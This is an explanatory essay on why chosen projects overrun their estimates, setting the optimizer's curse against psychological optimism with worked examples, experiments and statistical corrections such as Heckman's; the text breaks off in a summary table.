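People are also too pessimistic in some cases. They tend to overestimate how long short tasks will take, and they overestimate small risks such as dying in the coming year or being hurt in a terrorist attack. So there is no general rule that people underestimate time or danger.

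This could explain the late theses, since students who have never written one could all reasonably underestimate how hard it is. But it explains less well why people stay optimistic about familiar work. Students in a class surveyed by Buehler and colleagues said they had finished 68 per cent of their previous projects later than expected. People who learned properly from that experience would have started predicting later dates.

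Overestimation leads most directly to excessive risk, because someone who overrates a project may accept it when its true value is negative. Overplacement matters mainly in competitions, such as when a firm enters a market where only the best few entrants will make money, so it is weak evidence about other risks. Collins points out in *Overconfidence* that people's belief that they drive better than average is no evidence that overconfidence led an executive into a disastrous merger.

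Overprecision can also lead to excessive risk, even when estimates are right on average, because people who trust their estimates too much shrink them too little toward the class average. The ministry's worse class of projects is worth −1 on average, and the ministry should accept only those with estimates above 1. If it thinks the noise is half as large as it really is, it will accept every project with an estimate above 0.25. It will then build 19 per cent of the projects instead of 8 per cent, even though none of its estimators is optimistic and it knows the class average. It will expect the projects it builds to be worth 0.62 on average, when they are really worth about 0.01.

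People who are too sure of their estimates also leave too little margin for error. A builder who will pay a heavy penalty for finishing late should promise a date well after her best guess, and the less certain she is, the later it should be. Participants in the experiments in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* faced a similar choice, because overestimating and underestimating the correct answer had different consequences. They adjusted their estimates less than they should have, given how much they knew.

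### Can most people reasonably think they are above average?

Benoît and Dubra (2008) showed that surveys in which most drivers rate themselves better than the median driver don't prove that many overrate themselves. Researchers had drawn that conclusion because at most half of drivers can be better than the median. Benoît and Dubra made their argument in a working paper, *Overconfidence?*, and published it in 2011 as *Apparent Overconfidence*.

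In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) give an example with three equally common types of driver. In a given period, bad drivers have an 80 per cent chance of an accident, medium drivers 40 per cent and good drivers none. At first nobody knows which type they are. If there are 300 of each, then after one period 60 bad drivers, 180 medium drivers and all 300 good drivers have had no accident. Each of these 540 people should think they have a 300 in 540 chance, or 56 per cent, of being a good driver. So 540 of the 900 drivers, or 60 per cent, can correctly say that they are probably in the top third.

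There is a limit to how far this can go, because if everyone is reasoning well, the probabilities they assign have to match how many people really are in the top group. Suppose seven people out of ten each think they have at least a 50 per cent chance of being in the top three. If they were all right about their chances, on average at least 3.5 of them would be in the top three, which is impossible. If only six think so, the expected number can be three, and they could all be reasoning correctly. In general, the share of people who think they are in the top group, multiplied by the probability they assign to it, can't be larger than the share of people in that group.

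Surveys that ask people to rank themselves rarely ask how likely they think that rank is. In a 1981 survey by Ola Svenson, 82.5 per cent of the American participants placed themselves in the top 30 per cent of the group for driving skill. If they meant that they were more likely than not to be there, and were right about their chances, we would expect at least 41 per cent of the group to be in the top 30 per cent, so some of them must have overestimated their chances. But they may have meant that their expected skill was at that level, and Benoît and Dubra show that this could be rational.

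To get round this, Benoît, Dubra and Moore had 129 people take a quiz of 20 maths and logic puzzles and then choose between bets. In one choice, people could either win $10 if their score was in the top half of earlier test-takers or take a 50 per cent chance of $10. By the rule above, almost everyone could reasonably prefer to bet on their score, so the researchers added two stricter tests. Rational updating could not explain the results if more than 60 per cent of people preferred a bet on being in the top 30 per cent to a 50 per cent chance, or if more than 83 per cent preferred a bet on being in the top half to a 60 per cent chance.

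The 2009 paper found no overconfidence of this kind. But the published version, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), reports two experiments on easy quizzes in which people ranked themselves higher than rational updating allows. This conclusion assumes that the participants cared only about the money, since someone who enjoys betting on her own ability might do so without overrating it. An earlier draft by Benoît and colleagues also made the conclusion conditional on people understanding what sort of quiz they were taking. Someone who didn't realise that a quiz was easy for everyone could reasonably think that a high score put her near the top.

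The objection therefore weakens the evidence from the older surveys but doesn't rule out overplacement. It doesn't apply to the studies of completion times, because those compare people's predictions with when they actually finished.

### From student assignments to large investments

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo use the thesis study to explain why large projects overrun, and say that the findings are not limited to the laboratory. As evidence, they cite company investments, mergers and new ventures that did worse than their managers had expected. In one study they cite, more than 80 per cent of start-ups missed their market-share target. But all of these ventures had gone ahead, so selection could have produced some or all of the shortfall. Only the student experiments rule out selection, so attributing the whole overrun to psychology requires combining them with the business records.

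The tutorial study shows that people can be optimistic when nothing has been selected, but not how much optimism to expect in a large investment. Even among students, the average overrun varied from 24 per cent for the tutorial to 64 per cent for the thesis and 84 per cent for the tasks for the coming week. The tutorial overrun disappeared when students applied their past experience to the tutorial. These are errors in time, and a project that takes 24 per cent longer doesn't necessarily cost 24 per cent more. The students also had little to lose by predicting too early a date for the tutorial, as long as they met the deadline.

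Forecasts for a railway could be more optimistic than a student's forecast for an assignment, because a railway has many more steps that can go wrong and a team plans it. Buehler and colleagues note that groups often make more extreme judgements than individuals. Railway forecasts could also be less optimistic, because professionals with records of past projects prepare them and other officials check them. Those officials are in much the same position as the students who predicted when someone else would finish, and who erred on the side of pessimism.

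## Can the two explanations be the same thing?

The selection account does not require flawed judgement from the people who make the estimates, but the same is not true of the people who use them. A user can correct the estimates by shrinking each one toward her prior before she chooses. If she is disappointed decade after decade, either she is not making this correction or she is using a prior that other well-informed people would dispute.

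In a ministry, engineers make the estimates and ministers use them, so the forecasts can be sound while the ministers misread them. The founder of a business does both. Suppose a founder honestly estimates that her business is worth 2, when businesses with that estimate are worth 1 on average. If she goes ahead expecting 2, a statistician will say she has fallen for the optimizer's curse, and a psychologist will say she trusts her own estimate too much, which is overprecision. Both are describing her failure to lower her estimate from 2 to 1.

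The two explanations overlap only partly. The students in the tutorial study by Buehler and colleagues were too optimistic about a task that nobody had selected, so a failure to allow for selection can't explain their optimism. But they did skip the similar step of applying their own past delays to the new task.

### Rational people with different priors

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen argued that people can overrate what they choose even if each of them reasons correctly. In his model, people start from different beliefs, and someone who picks the action she thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances she overestimates than one whose chances she underestimates.

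Suppose many founders want to launch the same new product, and each can sell it either through shops or online. Nobody has tried either yet. Each method actually works 60 per cent of the time, but half the founders believe that shops work 70 per cent of the time and half believe 50 per cent. Beliefs about online selling are split the same way, independently of beliefs about shops, so there are four equally common kinds of founder.

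| Belief about shops | Belief about online | Choice | Chance she expects | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Either | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 50% | Shops | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | Online | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | Either | 50% | 60% |
| Average: 60% | 60% | | 65% | 60% |

The founders' beliefs about each way of selling are right on average, but their beliefs about the way they chose are 5 points too high. If they disagreed more, with half believing 80 per cent and half 40, the overestimate would be 10 points. With a third way to sell, and the original beliefs, it would be 7.5 points. According to *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005), Van den Steen shows that, in general, the overestimate grows with disagreement and with the number of options. The arithmetic is the same as in the optimizer's curse, with beliefs in place of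 estimates.

The difference is in how things look to the people involved. Suppose Anna gives shops a 70 per cent chance of working and online selling 50 per cent, while Ben gives the reverse. An outside observer who knows that both work 60 per cent of the time will say that each of them is 10 points too optimistic about their preferred option. Anna thinks Ben is 20 points too optimistic, and he thinks the same of her. But neither has any reason to lower their own figure, because it is what they believe after weighing everything they know, so they see no noise in it to remove.

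Other apparent biases follow from the same disagreement. Anna expects to do better than the other founders because half of them sell online, which she believes brings their average success rate down to 60 per cent. She also thinks that choosing shops raised her chances by 20 percentage points, though the choice made no difference. She will credit that choice if she succeeds but will probably blame bad luck if she fails, because she will still think she took the better option.

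Whether Anna is making a mistake depends on where her 70 per cent came from. If it came from a small market test, and Ben ran an equally good test that pointed the other way, she should move towards him when she hears about it. If she doesn't, she is treating a noisy signal as the truth, which is the ordinary failure to shrink a noisy estimate. If their beliefs differ for no reason that either would accept as evidence, no formula requires her to move. Many economists assume that rational people with the same information must hold the same beliefs, so they would not call Anna and Ben rational. Without that assumption, the two can go on disagreeing in good faith. Anna is not optimistic in general, though, because she underestimates online selling by as much as she overestimates shops.

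A public record of results should end the disagreement. If Anna's belief about shops is as firm as if she had already seen seven out of ten businesses succeed with one, then learning that 60 out of 100 real businesses succeeded lowers her estimate from 70 per cent to 61 per cent (67 out of 110). So Van den Steen's mechanism suits new products and untried technologies, which lack such a record, better than roads or office buildings.

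Differences of opinion can also make people too sure of their estimates, so they shrink them too little. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, explains that people give the most weight to the information whose precision they overrate. Suppose a founder has two market studies, each with an error variance of 1 and therefore a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1. She thinks one has a precision of 1.5 and the other 0.5, so she is right on average. Given those beliefs, she sensibly gives the first study three quarters of the weight and believes the combined estimate has a variance of 0.5. Its real variance is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, so she is overconfident.

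### Thinking oneself the exception

Anna would learn from a record of how well shops work, but a record may show how a group did without identifying the members who did well. Al-Najjar and Uhlig (2026) argue in *Rational Disagreement* that people can then all agree on the record and each still believe they are the exception. If a few projects finish on time and most don't, each manager may think hers is one of the few. At most a few of them can be right, but nobody, including an outside economist, can tell which.

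In the main example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. One firm has an 80 per cent chance of low production costs and the other a 20 per cent chance. Both know that one of them is the good firm, but nothing in the record shows which. Before deciding, each firm learns its own entry cost, which is between 0 and 1. If both think they are equally likely to be the good firm, each enters when its entry cost is below about 0.52, and together they make 0.27 on average.

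If each firm is instead certain that it is the good one, then with the same payoffs each enters when its entry cost is below about 0.76. Together the two firms expect 0.57 and get 0.15. The good firm gets what it expected and the bad firm loses 0.14 on average, so the pair overestimates its total payoff even though the good firm made no error.

This kind of disagreement can persist no matter how much anonymous data people see, but only if people differ enough. Al-Najjar and Uhlig expect more collective optimism among entrepreneurs and academics than in repetitive manual work, because nobody can reasonably think they are special where everyone gets similar results.

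They offer their model as an explanation of the planning fallacy, but it has difficulty there because people know their own record as well as the group's. The students whom Buehler and colleagues surveyed knew that they had usually finished late. A student with that history can't reasonably assume that others will finish late but she won't. The model works better for people without such a record, such as someone starting her first company.

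Santos-Pinto and Sobel apply a similar idea to how people rank themselves. People disagree about which skills make a good driver, and each practises the skills she thinks matter. A city driver works on parking, and someone in a cold climate works on handling snow. Each then compares herself with others by her own standard, so if drivers differed only in which skills they valued, every one of them would think herself the best. None of them need be wrong about how well she parks. Their rankings are wrong only when somebody else sets the standard, as an insurer does by counting accidents.

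### Entering a crowded market

In a competition, people have to judge their rivals as well as themselves, and the rivals have also chosen to be there. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, studied this in an experiment. Participants decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with an announced capacity, such as four places. The entrants who ranked within the capacity shared $50, with the largest share for the highest rank, and every other entrant lost $10. With four places, nine entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers would lose the same $50 that the four winners gained. In some rounds the experimenters set the ranks at random, and in others they based them on participants' scores on a test of skill. The participants knew which rule applied but did not learn their rank until they had made all their choices.

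More people entered when ranks depended on skill. Most of them forecast the number of entrants without bias, so they had not overlooked the competition. According to Al-Najjar and Uhlig, most participants expected to make a profit themselves while correctly forecasting that the entrants as a group would lose money. The entrants can't all have been right about their own profits.

Camerer and Lovallo also ran sessions with people who had volunteered after hearing that their pay would depend partly on skill. The skill rule increased entry by more in these sessions, even though each volunteer's rivals had also thought themselves good enough to come. Camerer and Lovallo called this *reference group neglect*. Suppose a woman knows that she is better at trivia than 70 per cent of students. If only the better half of students volunteer, she is better than just 40 per cent of her rivals. Her estimate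 of her own skill is correct, but she will overestimate her chance of winning if she makes the psychological error of ignoring this selection effect.

In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* (2012), Hogarth and Karelaia object to one step in this argument. Someone who knows nothing about her rank may sensibly stay out of a small market, and someone with even a rough idea that she is good may sensibly enter it, so higher entry under the skill rule doesn't prove overconfidence. This is a fair point, but in their model one person's payoff doesn't depend on how many others enter, whereas in the experiment every surplus entrant cost the group $10. The objection also doesn't address the forecasts of a loss for the group or the larger effect among volunteers.

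Hogarth and Karelaia's model is more useful for interpreting the failure rates of new businesses. In their working paper, each potential entrepreneur has a true skill and an estimate of it. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Everyone who enters the market pays an entry cost. In a medium-sized market, entrants succeed if their true skill is above 0.5, as it is for the top 31 per cent of people, and they earn the amount by which it exceeds 0.5. Each person knows how unreliable such estimates are and enters only if she expects to make money, which requires an estimate above about 1.2. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each setting, then did the same for populations whose estimates were too low or too high on average.

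| Average error in all 100 people's estimates | Share who enter | Share of entrants who fail | Share of non-entrants who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 (underconfident) | 1.7% | 20.2% | 30.0% |
| −0.5 | 4.4% | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| 0 (no bias) | 11.3% | 34.9% | 26.4% |
| +0.5 | 23.8% | 43.6% | 22.8% |
| +0.9 (overconfident) | 37.9% | 50.1% | 19.2% |

With no bias, about a third of entrants fail, and a fifth fail even in the most underconfident population. Hogarth and Karelaia call this *excess entry* and conclude that it follows from imperfect judgement and doesn't show that entrants are overconfident.

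Entrants in the unbiased population allow for their own unreliability before they decide, so failure is not the same as disappointment. The working paper gives the entry cost as 0.1, but its formula produces the cut-offs it reports only if the cost is 0.4. At that cost, the model's payoffs imply that an unbiased entrant gets back about 0.56 on average. These entrants know that a third of them will fail, and they are right to enter. In the most overconfident population, entrants get back only about 0.36 on average, so they lose money as a group. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence of optimism. An average loss is better evidence if the entrants cared mainly about money.

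Surveys of people who run businesses have a related weakness. In the unbiased population, entrants' raw estimates of their own skill average about 0.85 above the truth because people with lower estimates stayed out. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, notes that this is Harrison and March's point about choosing the highest estimate, where one option is to do nothing.

Hogarth and Karelaia cite a 1988 survey in which 81 per cent of 2,994 entrepreneurs put their chances of success at 70 per cent or more, and a third were certain of succeeding. Together, those answers imply an average expected chance of at least two thirds. By one estimate in the same paper, about a third of new firms fail within four years, which would make the entrepreneurs' optimism smaller than it first appears. By another, three quarters of new businesses don't last more than five years, though some of those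 close without having failed. More telling, only 39 per cent gave any business like theirs a chance of 70 per cent or more. One would expect that gap if each owner believed her own business was an exception, with or without good reason.

### Adding up the causes

Since selection and optimism can act together, it helps to have a model that contains both. Suppose that each estimate error has three parts:

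estimate error = shared optimism + dispositional optimism + noise

Shared optimism is the same for everyone. Dispositional optimism differs between people, averages zero across them, and stays with a person from one estimate to the next. Noise is new in each estimate. The figures that follow are invented to show how these three parts combine.

Three people each consider a different option, and all three options have the same true value. Shared optimism raises each estimate by 0.2. Dispositional optimism and noise are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The person with the highest estimate goes ahead. We can calculate her expected error in three steps.

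1. Apart from shared optimism, the errors have a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.
2. The highest of three such errors is on average 0.85 above the mean. Adding the shared optimism of 0.2 gives an expected error of about 1.05.
3. The 0.85 divides between disposition and noise in proportion to their squares, 36 to 64. About 0.30 of it is dispositional optimism and 0.54 is noise.

Of the 1.05, about 0.20 is shared optimism, 0.30 is dispositional optimism and 0.54 is noise, with the small difference due to rounding. If the same person makes another estimate that plays no part in deciding whether anyone goes ahead, the noise will average zero but the other two parts will remain, so she will overestimate by about 0.50 on average.

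The more people there are who could go ahead, the more optimistic the one who does.

| Number of people | Expected error of the person who goes ahead | Shared optimism | Dispositional optimism | Noise | Expected error of her next, unselected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.10 |

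Both explanations apply to the dispositional column. The 0.30 is a real trait of the person, and a psychologist who tested her would find it. It is also a result of selection, because a person picked at random from the three would on average have no dispositional optimism. In a similar way, basketball players are tall both because of their genes and because coaches recruit tall people. The same reasoning would apply to the least worried of several AI developers.

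Selection of optimistic people doesn't require a contest. Suppose every member of a large population considers a venture that is worth nothing, and enters if her estimate is above 1. With the same three parts, about 21 per cent enter. Their average error is 1.57, of which 0.20 is shared, 0.49 dispositional and 0.87 noise. The entrants' next unselected estimates will be too high by 0.69 on average, and those of the people who stayed out by only 0.07. A study that compared the two groups would correctly find that entrepreneurs are more optimistic than other people. But it wouldn't show that running a business had made them more optimistic, or that people in general are as optimistic as entrepreneurs.

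The model is simplified. Three people who rely on the same consultant will share some of their noise, so the highest estimate will stand out less, and a person's disposition may change if losing money makes her more careful. The size of a person's next error depends heavily on how much of the variation comes from disposition and how much from noise, which we cannot infer from the first disappointment. If disposition had a standard deviation of 0.8 and noise 0.6, the estimate of the person who went ahead would be too high by 1.05 and her next by 0.74. If there were no dispositional differences and noise had a standard deviation of 1, the first error would again be 1.05, but the next would be 0.20.

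## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart?

Selection and optimism can produce the same average overrun, so records of more finished projects make the estimate of that average more precise but don't show how much of it comes from each. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

The usual analysis compares estimates with results for the chosen options alone, which can greatly overstate optimism bias. In a simulation by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, decision-makers chose 100 times among three to ten options. Every estimate was 0.2 too high before noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 was added. In total, the decision-makers got 45 less than they expected. The built-in overestimate accounted for 20 of that, and selection among noisy estimates accounted for the rest. The usual analysis would put the built-in overestimate at 0.45 per option and attribute the whole 45 to it.

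### What selection implies

Eliasson and Fosgerau worked out what to expect if selection is the only cause. In their model, X is a project's true payoff and Y is its forecast payoff, which depends on X and on random noise ε. The estimate error is Y − X. A project goes ahead if Z = g(Y − c, δ) is above zero, where c is the bar that projects have to clear and δ stands for everything else that sways the decision, such as politics. A higher forecast always raises Z, but it doesn't have to settle the matter. Writing E(A | B) for the average of A among cases where B holds, Eliasson and Fosgerau state four propositions:

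1. Forecasts for the projects that go ahead are too high on average: E(Y − X | Z > 0) > 0.
2. The higher the bar, the larger this average error: E(Y − X | Z > 0) rises with c.
3. If the noise simply adds to the payoff, so that Y = X + ε, then the error among projects that go ahead is smaller for better projects: E(Y − X | X = x, Z > 0) falls as x rises.
4. If better projects get higher forecasts, the projects that go ahead are better than the average candidate, E(X | Z > 0) > E(X), and their lead grows with c.

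The last of these doesn't help separate the explanations, because it would still be true if every forecast were too high by the same amount. The other three help, but two need qualifying.

Eliasson and Fosgerau assume only that errors average zero over all candidates. This isn't enough to prove that chosen projects disappoint, because correctly shrunk estimates also meet that condition, and a decision-maker who uses them is not disappointed on average. The proof also needs forecasts to be right on average among projects with any given true payoff, as Smith and Winkler assumed.

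Raising the bar doesn't always raise the average error, because it also changes which kinds of project clear it. Suppose half the candidates are worth about 0 and half about 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With the bar at 0, all the good projects get through, along with the half of the poor ones that look better than they are, and the average error is 0.27. Raising the bar to 5 lets through practically only good projects, and the average error falls close to zero. If true payoffs and noise both follow bell curves, as in the yes-or-no example, the average error rises with the bar.

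### Projects that nobody chose

The most direct test is to check the estimates for candidates that did not go ahead. If every estimate in the yes-or-no example also includes 0.3 of shared optimism, the ministry accepts 58 per cent of the projects. It overestimates those by 0.77 on average and underestimates the rejected ones by 0.36. Weighted by the groups' shares, these errors average 0.30, which equals the added optimism. With selection alone, they would cancel out. If the ministry were optimistic but ignored its estimates when choosing, it would overestimate both groups by the same amount on average.

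A rejected railway never has a final cost to compare with its estimate. Investors, as Vilkkumaa and Liesiö point out, can look up how the shares they didn't buy have done. For public works, the closest equivalent is a check on one part of the appraisal. Planners assessing a road forecast traffic both with and without it. Nicolaisen and Næss (2013), in *The (in)accuracy of travel demand forecasts in the case of no-build alternatives*, compared the "without" forecasts with traffic counts for 35 planned roads in Denmark and Britain that had not been built by the forecast year. Traffic was 7 per cent below the forecast on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 11 per cent. Overestimating traffic on the old network exaggerates the congestion that a new road would relieve, which makes the road look more valuable.

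If all these roads had been rejected, selection should have produced errors in the opposite direction. But the sample includes roads that were only late, and many of those had presumably been approved, perhaps with help from alarming forecasts. Optimism may not be the cause either, because Nicolaisen and Næss suspect that planners applied a fixed yearly growth rate and ignored drivers who change their habits when roads fill up. Anyone who uses that method makes the same error, whatever their temperament. A test on rejected projects can therefore separate selection from shared error, but it can't show whether the shared error comes from psychology, a bad method or deceit.

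A funding lottery would be as useful as a record of rejected projects. If a funder draws winners at random from a pool of applications, the winners' average error matches the pool's, apart from chance. Buehler and colleagues similarly avoided selection in their tutorial study by giving everyone the task. With real projects, though, applicants have already decided that their idea is worth an application, so the pool may reflect an earlier round of selection.

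### Patterns among projects that went ahead

A researcher who has no results for rejected projects may still know how many were rejected. If selection matters, a funder that accepts one proposal in ten should be more disappointed than one that accepts half. In the yes-or-no example, raising the bar from 0 to 1 increased the average error and cut the share accepted from 50 to 24 per cent. Eliasson and Fosgerau get the same pattern when they simulate choices among real Swedish transport proposals. If every estimator is equally optimistic and there is no noise, the share accepted does not affect the average error. But stiffer competition also gives promoters more reason to exaggerate their figures, so a larger error among the strictest funders could come from selection or from deliberate exaggeration.

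Another pattern is that selection produces larger overestimates among projects that turn out worse. A poor project has to be overestimated to be accepted, while a very good one is accepted anyway. Eliasson and Fosgerau recommend this test because it requires only the estimates and results of finished projects. In the yes-or-no example, accepted projects that are truly worth −1 are overestimated by 1.53 on average, compared with 0.80 for those worth 0, 0.29 for those worth 1 and 0.06 for those worth 2.

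If every estimate were 0.3 higher and the bar were also raised by 0.3, the ministry would accept the same projects as before. Each of those four errors would grow by 0.3, and the differences between them would stay the same. Shared optimism raises every error equally without changing the slope, so a downward slope can reveal selection but doesn't rule out optimism.

A slope can also appear when nobody has selected anything. Researchers see the realised payoff, which includes luck after the decision. If a railway loses passengers to a recession, its payoff falls and its apparent error grows. If the ministry built every candidate, and later luck had half the standard deviation of the true values, the apparent error would still fall by 0.2 for each extra unit of realised payoff. Cautious forecasters, who pull their estimates towards the class average, also create a slope. If they weight their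 own estimate and a class average of zero equally, their forecasts average 1 for projects worth 2 and −1 for projects worth −2, whether or not anyone chooses among the projects. Few payoff records are good enough to remove both problems.

It may be more useful to look at forecasts that played no part in the decision. A ministry that picks the railway with the lowest estimated cost will tend to pick one whose cost was underestimated, but its choice doesn't favour underestimates of, say, how many trains bad weather will cancel. If selection alone explains the optimism, the forecast of cancellations should be right on average, whereas a generally optimistic team would underestimate cancellations too.

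This is awkward to apply to the evidence from Norwegian roads. In *Do Planners Get it Right?*, Welde and Odeck (2011) found that traffic forecasts for toll roads were fairly accurate, while those for toll-free roads were generally too low. They suggest that planners may have ignored induced traffic, the trips that people make only because a new road exists. Planners who were hopeful about traffic would have produced the opposite error, and so would a ministry that favoured roads with high forecasts. But planners who underestimate traffic can also overestimate the time that drivers will save, because delays grow quickly as a lane nears capacity. Nicolaisen and Næss calculate that on a lane with a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour, 1,900 vehicles slow traffic by 21 per cent and 1,995 slow it by 43 per cent. A researcher therefore has to settle which direction counts as optimistic before looking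 at the data.

Errors in a project's different forecasts also tend to be correlated. Unexpectedly hard rock makes a tunnel both more expensive and late, so a ministry that chooses projects by estimated cost will also tend to choose ones with overoptimistic schedules. And if promoters distort only the figures that ministers look at, the other forecasts will be accurate, as they would be under selection with independent errors.

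### Asking again after the choice

When people choose the project with the best estimate, that estimate tends to be too favourable. Suppose a new team then estimates the chosen project from its own boreholes, so that its errors are independent of the old ones. If selection is the only cause, the new estimate is right on average. It therefore corrects the whole error at once, on average, and later revisions should go up about as often as down. If estimators are optimistic, the new estimate is still too favourable, and later revisions keep making the project look worse.

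HS2's published cost estimate has risen three times since the 2020 go-ahead. One unlucky estimate in 2020 would not explain three increases, but each new estimate may have relied on the one before, and events after the decision caused part of the rise. HS2 is also weak evidence about projects in general, since people discuss it partly because its costs kept rising.

It isn't always clear when a project was chosen. *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects* (2017) examines cost increases on Norwegian road projects long before the decision to build. If officials drop ideas based on the first rough estimates, selection starts there, and estimates that rise before formal approval fit both explanations equally well. A researcher who assumes selection starts at formal approval would mistake the effects of that earlier selection for optimism.

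Researchers can also ask each person to estimate two different things. In the three-part model of error, with standard deviations of 0.6 for disposition and 0.8 for noise, a person's errors on the two estimates have a correlation of 0.36. With noise alone, the correlation is zero. Shared optimism doesn't affect the correlation because it raises everyone's errors equally, so researchers also have to look at the average error to detect it.

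If the second estimate also decides whether the person goes ahead, selection will affect it too. She may also repeat an error because she uses the same faulty method each time.

Track records of winning proposals are misleading for the same reason. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated six types of options competing repeatedly, like units of a company bidding for the same funds. One unit's estimates were unbiased, but an analyst who examined only the winning proposals would have ranked it the third most biased, because this approach exaggerated bias more for units with noisier estimates. A company that disciplined its units based on such records would partly be punishing those whose results are hardest to forecast.

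### Measuring the two parts

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also developed a way to estimate how much each cause contributes. The systematic part is the disappointment that would disappear if analysts first corrected every estimate for the error common to all of them, and the selection part is what would remain. For example, if every estimate in the six-project table had been £10 million higher, the systematic part would be £10 million and the selection part £25 million.

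The method requires the estimates of all the options but the results of only the chosen ones. It fills in the missing results by a procedure called expectation maximisation:

1. Start with rough guesses for four numbers: the average and spread of the true values, the systematic error, and the spread of the noise.
2. For each rejected option, use these guesses to infer its probable true value, by removing the systematic error from its estimate and then shrinking it.
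3. Recalculate the four numbers from all the options, using real results for the chosen ones and inferred results for the rest, and allowing for the uncertainty of the inferred ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the simulation of 100 decisions, this method put the systematic share at 49 per cent, close to the true 44. It works only if decision-makers chose by the recorded estimates. If they also relied on information missing from the records, the inferred values for the rejected options will be wrong.

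Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used real data on 5,610 California highway contracts from 2000 to 2014. Contractors sent the state's transport department 32,619 sealed bids, and the department chose one of the two lowest bids for 97 per cent of the contracts. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö treated the bid as the estimate and the department's final payment as the true cost. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11 per cent.

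We can't tell from the bids alone how much of their spread is noise, because contractors' real costs vary more on some contracts than on others. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö therefore measured the systematic error and the noise on the 131 contracts that attracted only one bid, where the department had no other bids to choose from. They concluded that every bid needed raising by 2.7 per cent, and then shrank the corrected bids towards the average cost for each contract.

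| Source of the overrun | Amount ($ billion) | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | 0.67 | 24% | 0–45% |
| Selection | 1.85 | 67% | 49–82% |
| Unexplained | 0.25 | 9% | 3–20% |

These shares concern the choice of a contractor after the state had decided to do the work, so they don't measure how much selection contributes when a government decides which roads to build. The systematic part also has several causes, including optimistic bidders, tactical bidding and engineers who understate the amount of work.

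The selection share is probably too high, because the method assumes that the errors in different bids are independent. But every contractor prices the same list of quantities, which the department's engineers draw up, so a mistake in the list affects all the bids. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö acknowledge that shared errors reduce the selection effect.

A rough check suggests that this matters. Their estimate of the noise has a standard deviation of nearly 13 per cent. If the errors were independent and contractors' real costs varied as much as the errors, the lowest of five bids (the median number per contract) would be about 10 per cent too low through selection alone. Yet the median contract overran by only 4.1 per cent, hardly more than the 3.5 per cent or so typical of single-bid contracts. The total overrun is as high as 11 per cent because larger contracts overran by more. If engineers understate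 the work more on large jobs, that is a systematic error, but a method that applies the same 2.7 per cent to every contract would count most of it as selection.

### Heckman's correction

Often researchers don't have estimates for the rejected projects but do know their type, size or region. The economist James Heckman developed a correction for samples of this kind, which Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied to women's labour supply. He treated selection as a variable that an ordinary regression wrongly leaves out. For projects, the model has two equations:

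estimate error = a + b × x + e

the project goes ahead if k × z + u > 0

Here x and z are known characteristics of the project, e and u are influences that the researcher can't see, and a, b and k are numbers to estimate. If e and u are correlated, perhaps because a lucky forecast raises both, then e does not average zero among the projects that went ahead. When both follow bell curves, the average of e among those projects is the covariance of e and u, divided by the standard deviation of u, times the inverse Mills ratio, λ. λ depends only on the project's chance of going ahead, and is about 0.2 for a chance of 90 per cent, 0.8 for 50 per cent and 1.8 for 10 per cent.

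In the yes-or-no example, half the projects go ahead, so λ is 0.80. The covariance divided by the standard deviation is 0.71. Multiplying this by λ gives an average error of 0.56 among the accepted projects.

A researcher doesn't know these numbers in advance and has to estimate them in stages, as *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) sets out for medical data:

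1. Take all the candidates, including the rejected ones, and use a probit regression to estimate each one's chance of going ahead from z.
2. Convert each chance into λ.
3. Take only the finished projects and regress their errors on x and λ.

The coefficient on λ measures selection. The sum a + b × x gives the error that a project of that kind would have without selection, so it captures shared optimism and any deception common to all promoters. Projects that were almost certain to go ahead are especially informative because their λ is near zero, so selection contributes little to their errors. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's single-bid contracts are informative for a similar reason.

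The correction assumes that both equations are linear and that e and u jointly follow a bell curve. It also works badly without an *exclusion restriction*, meaning a variable that affects whether a project goes ahead but has no direct effect on its error. A change of government just before the decision might qualify if it stopped some projects without affecting the accuracy of their estimates. Location in a marginal constituency might not qualify, because promoters who can count on political support may also be careless with their figures.

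If x and z contain the same variables, λ is nearly a copy of x, and the regression can't separate their effects. According to *Heckman imputation models for binary or continuous MNAR outcomes and MAR predictors*, this overlap inflates the standard errors. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes an estimator that needs neither the extra variable nor the bell-curve assumption, but researchers on overruns have barely begun to use even the original method. One exception, *Cost and schedule overrun in Government IT projects* (2020), applies it to 48 finished Danish government projects to correct for sampling bias. The study reports lower average cost overruns than earlier work, but 48 projects is a small sample for separating two causes.

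### The tests side by side

The table gives the predictions for two pure cases. In the first, choices depend on unbiased but noisy estimates. In the second, every estimator is optimistic by the same amount and there is no noise.

| Evidence | Selection alone | Shared optimism alone | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of finished projects | Positive | Positive | Both causes give the same result |
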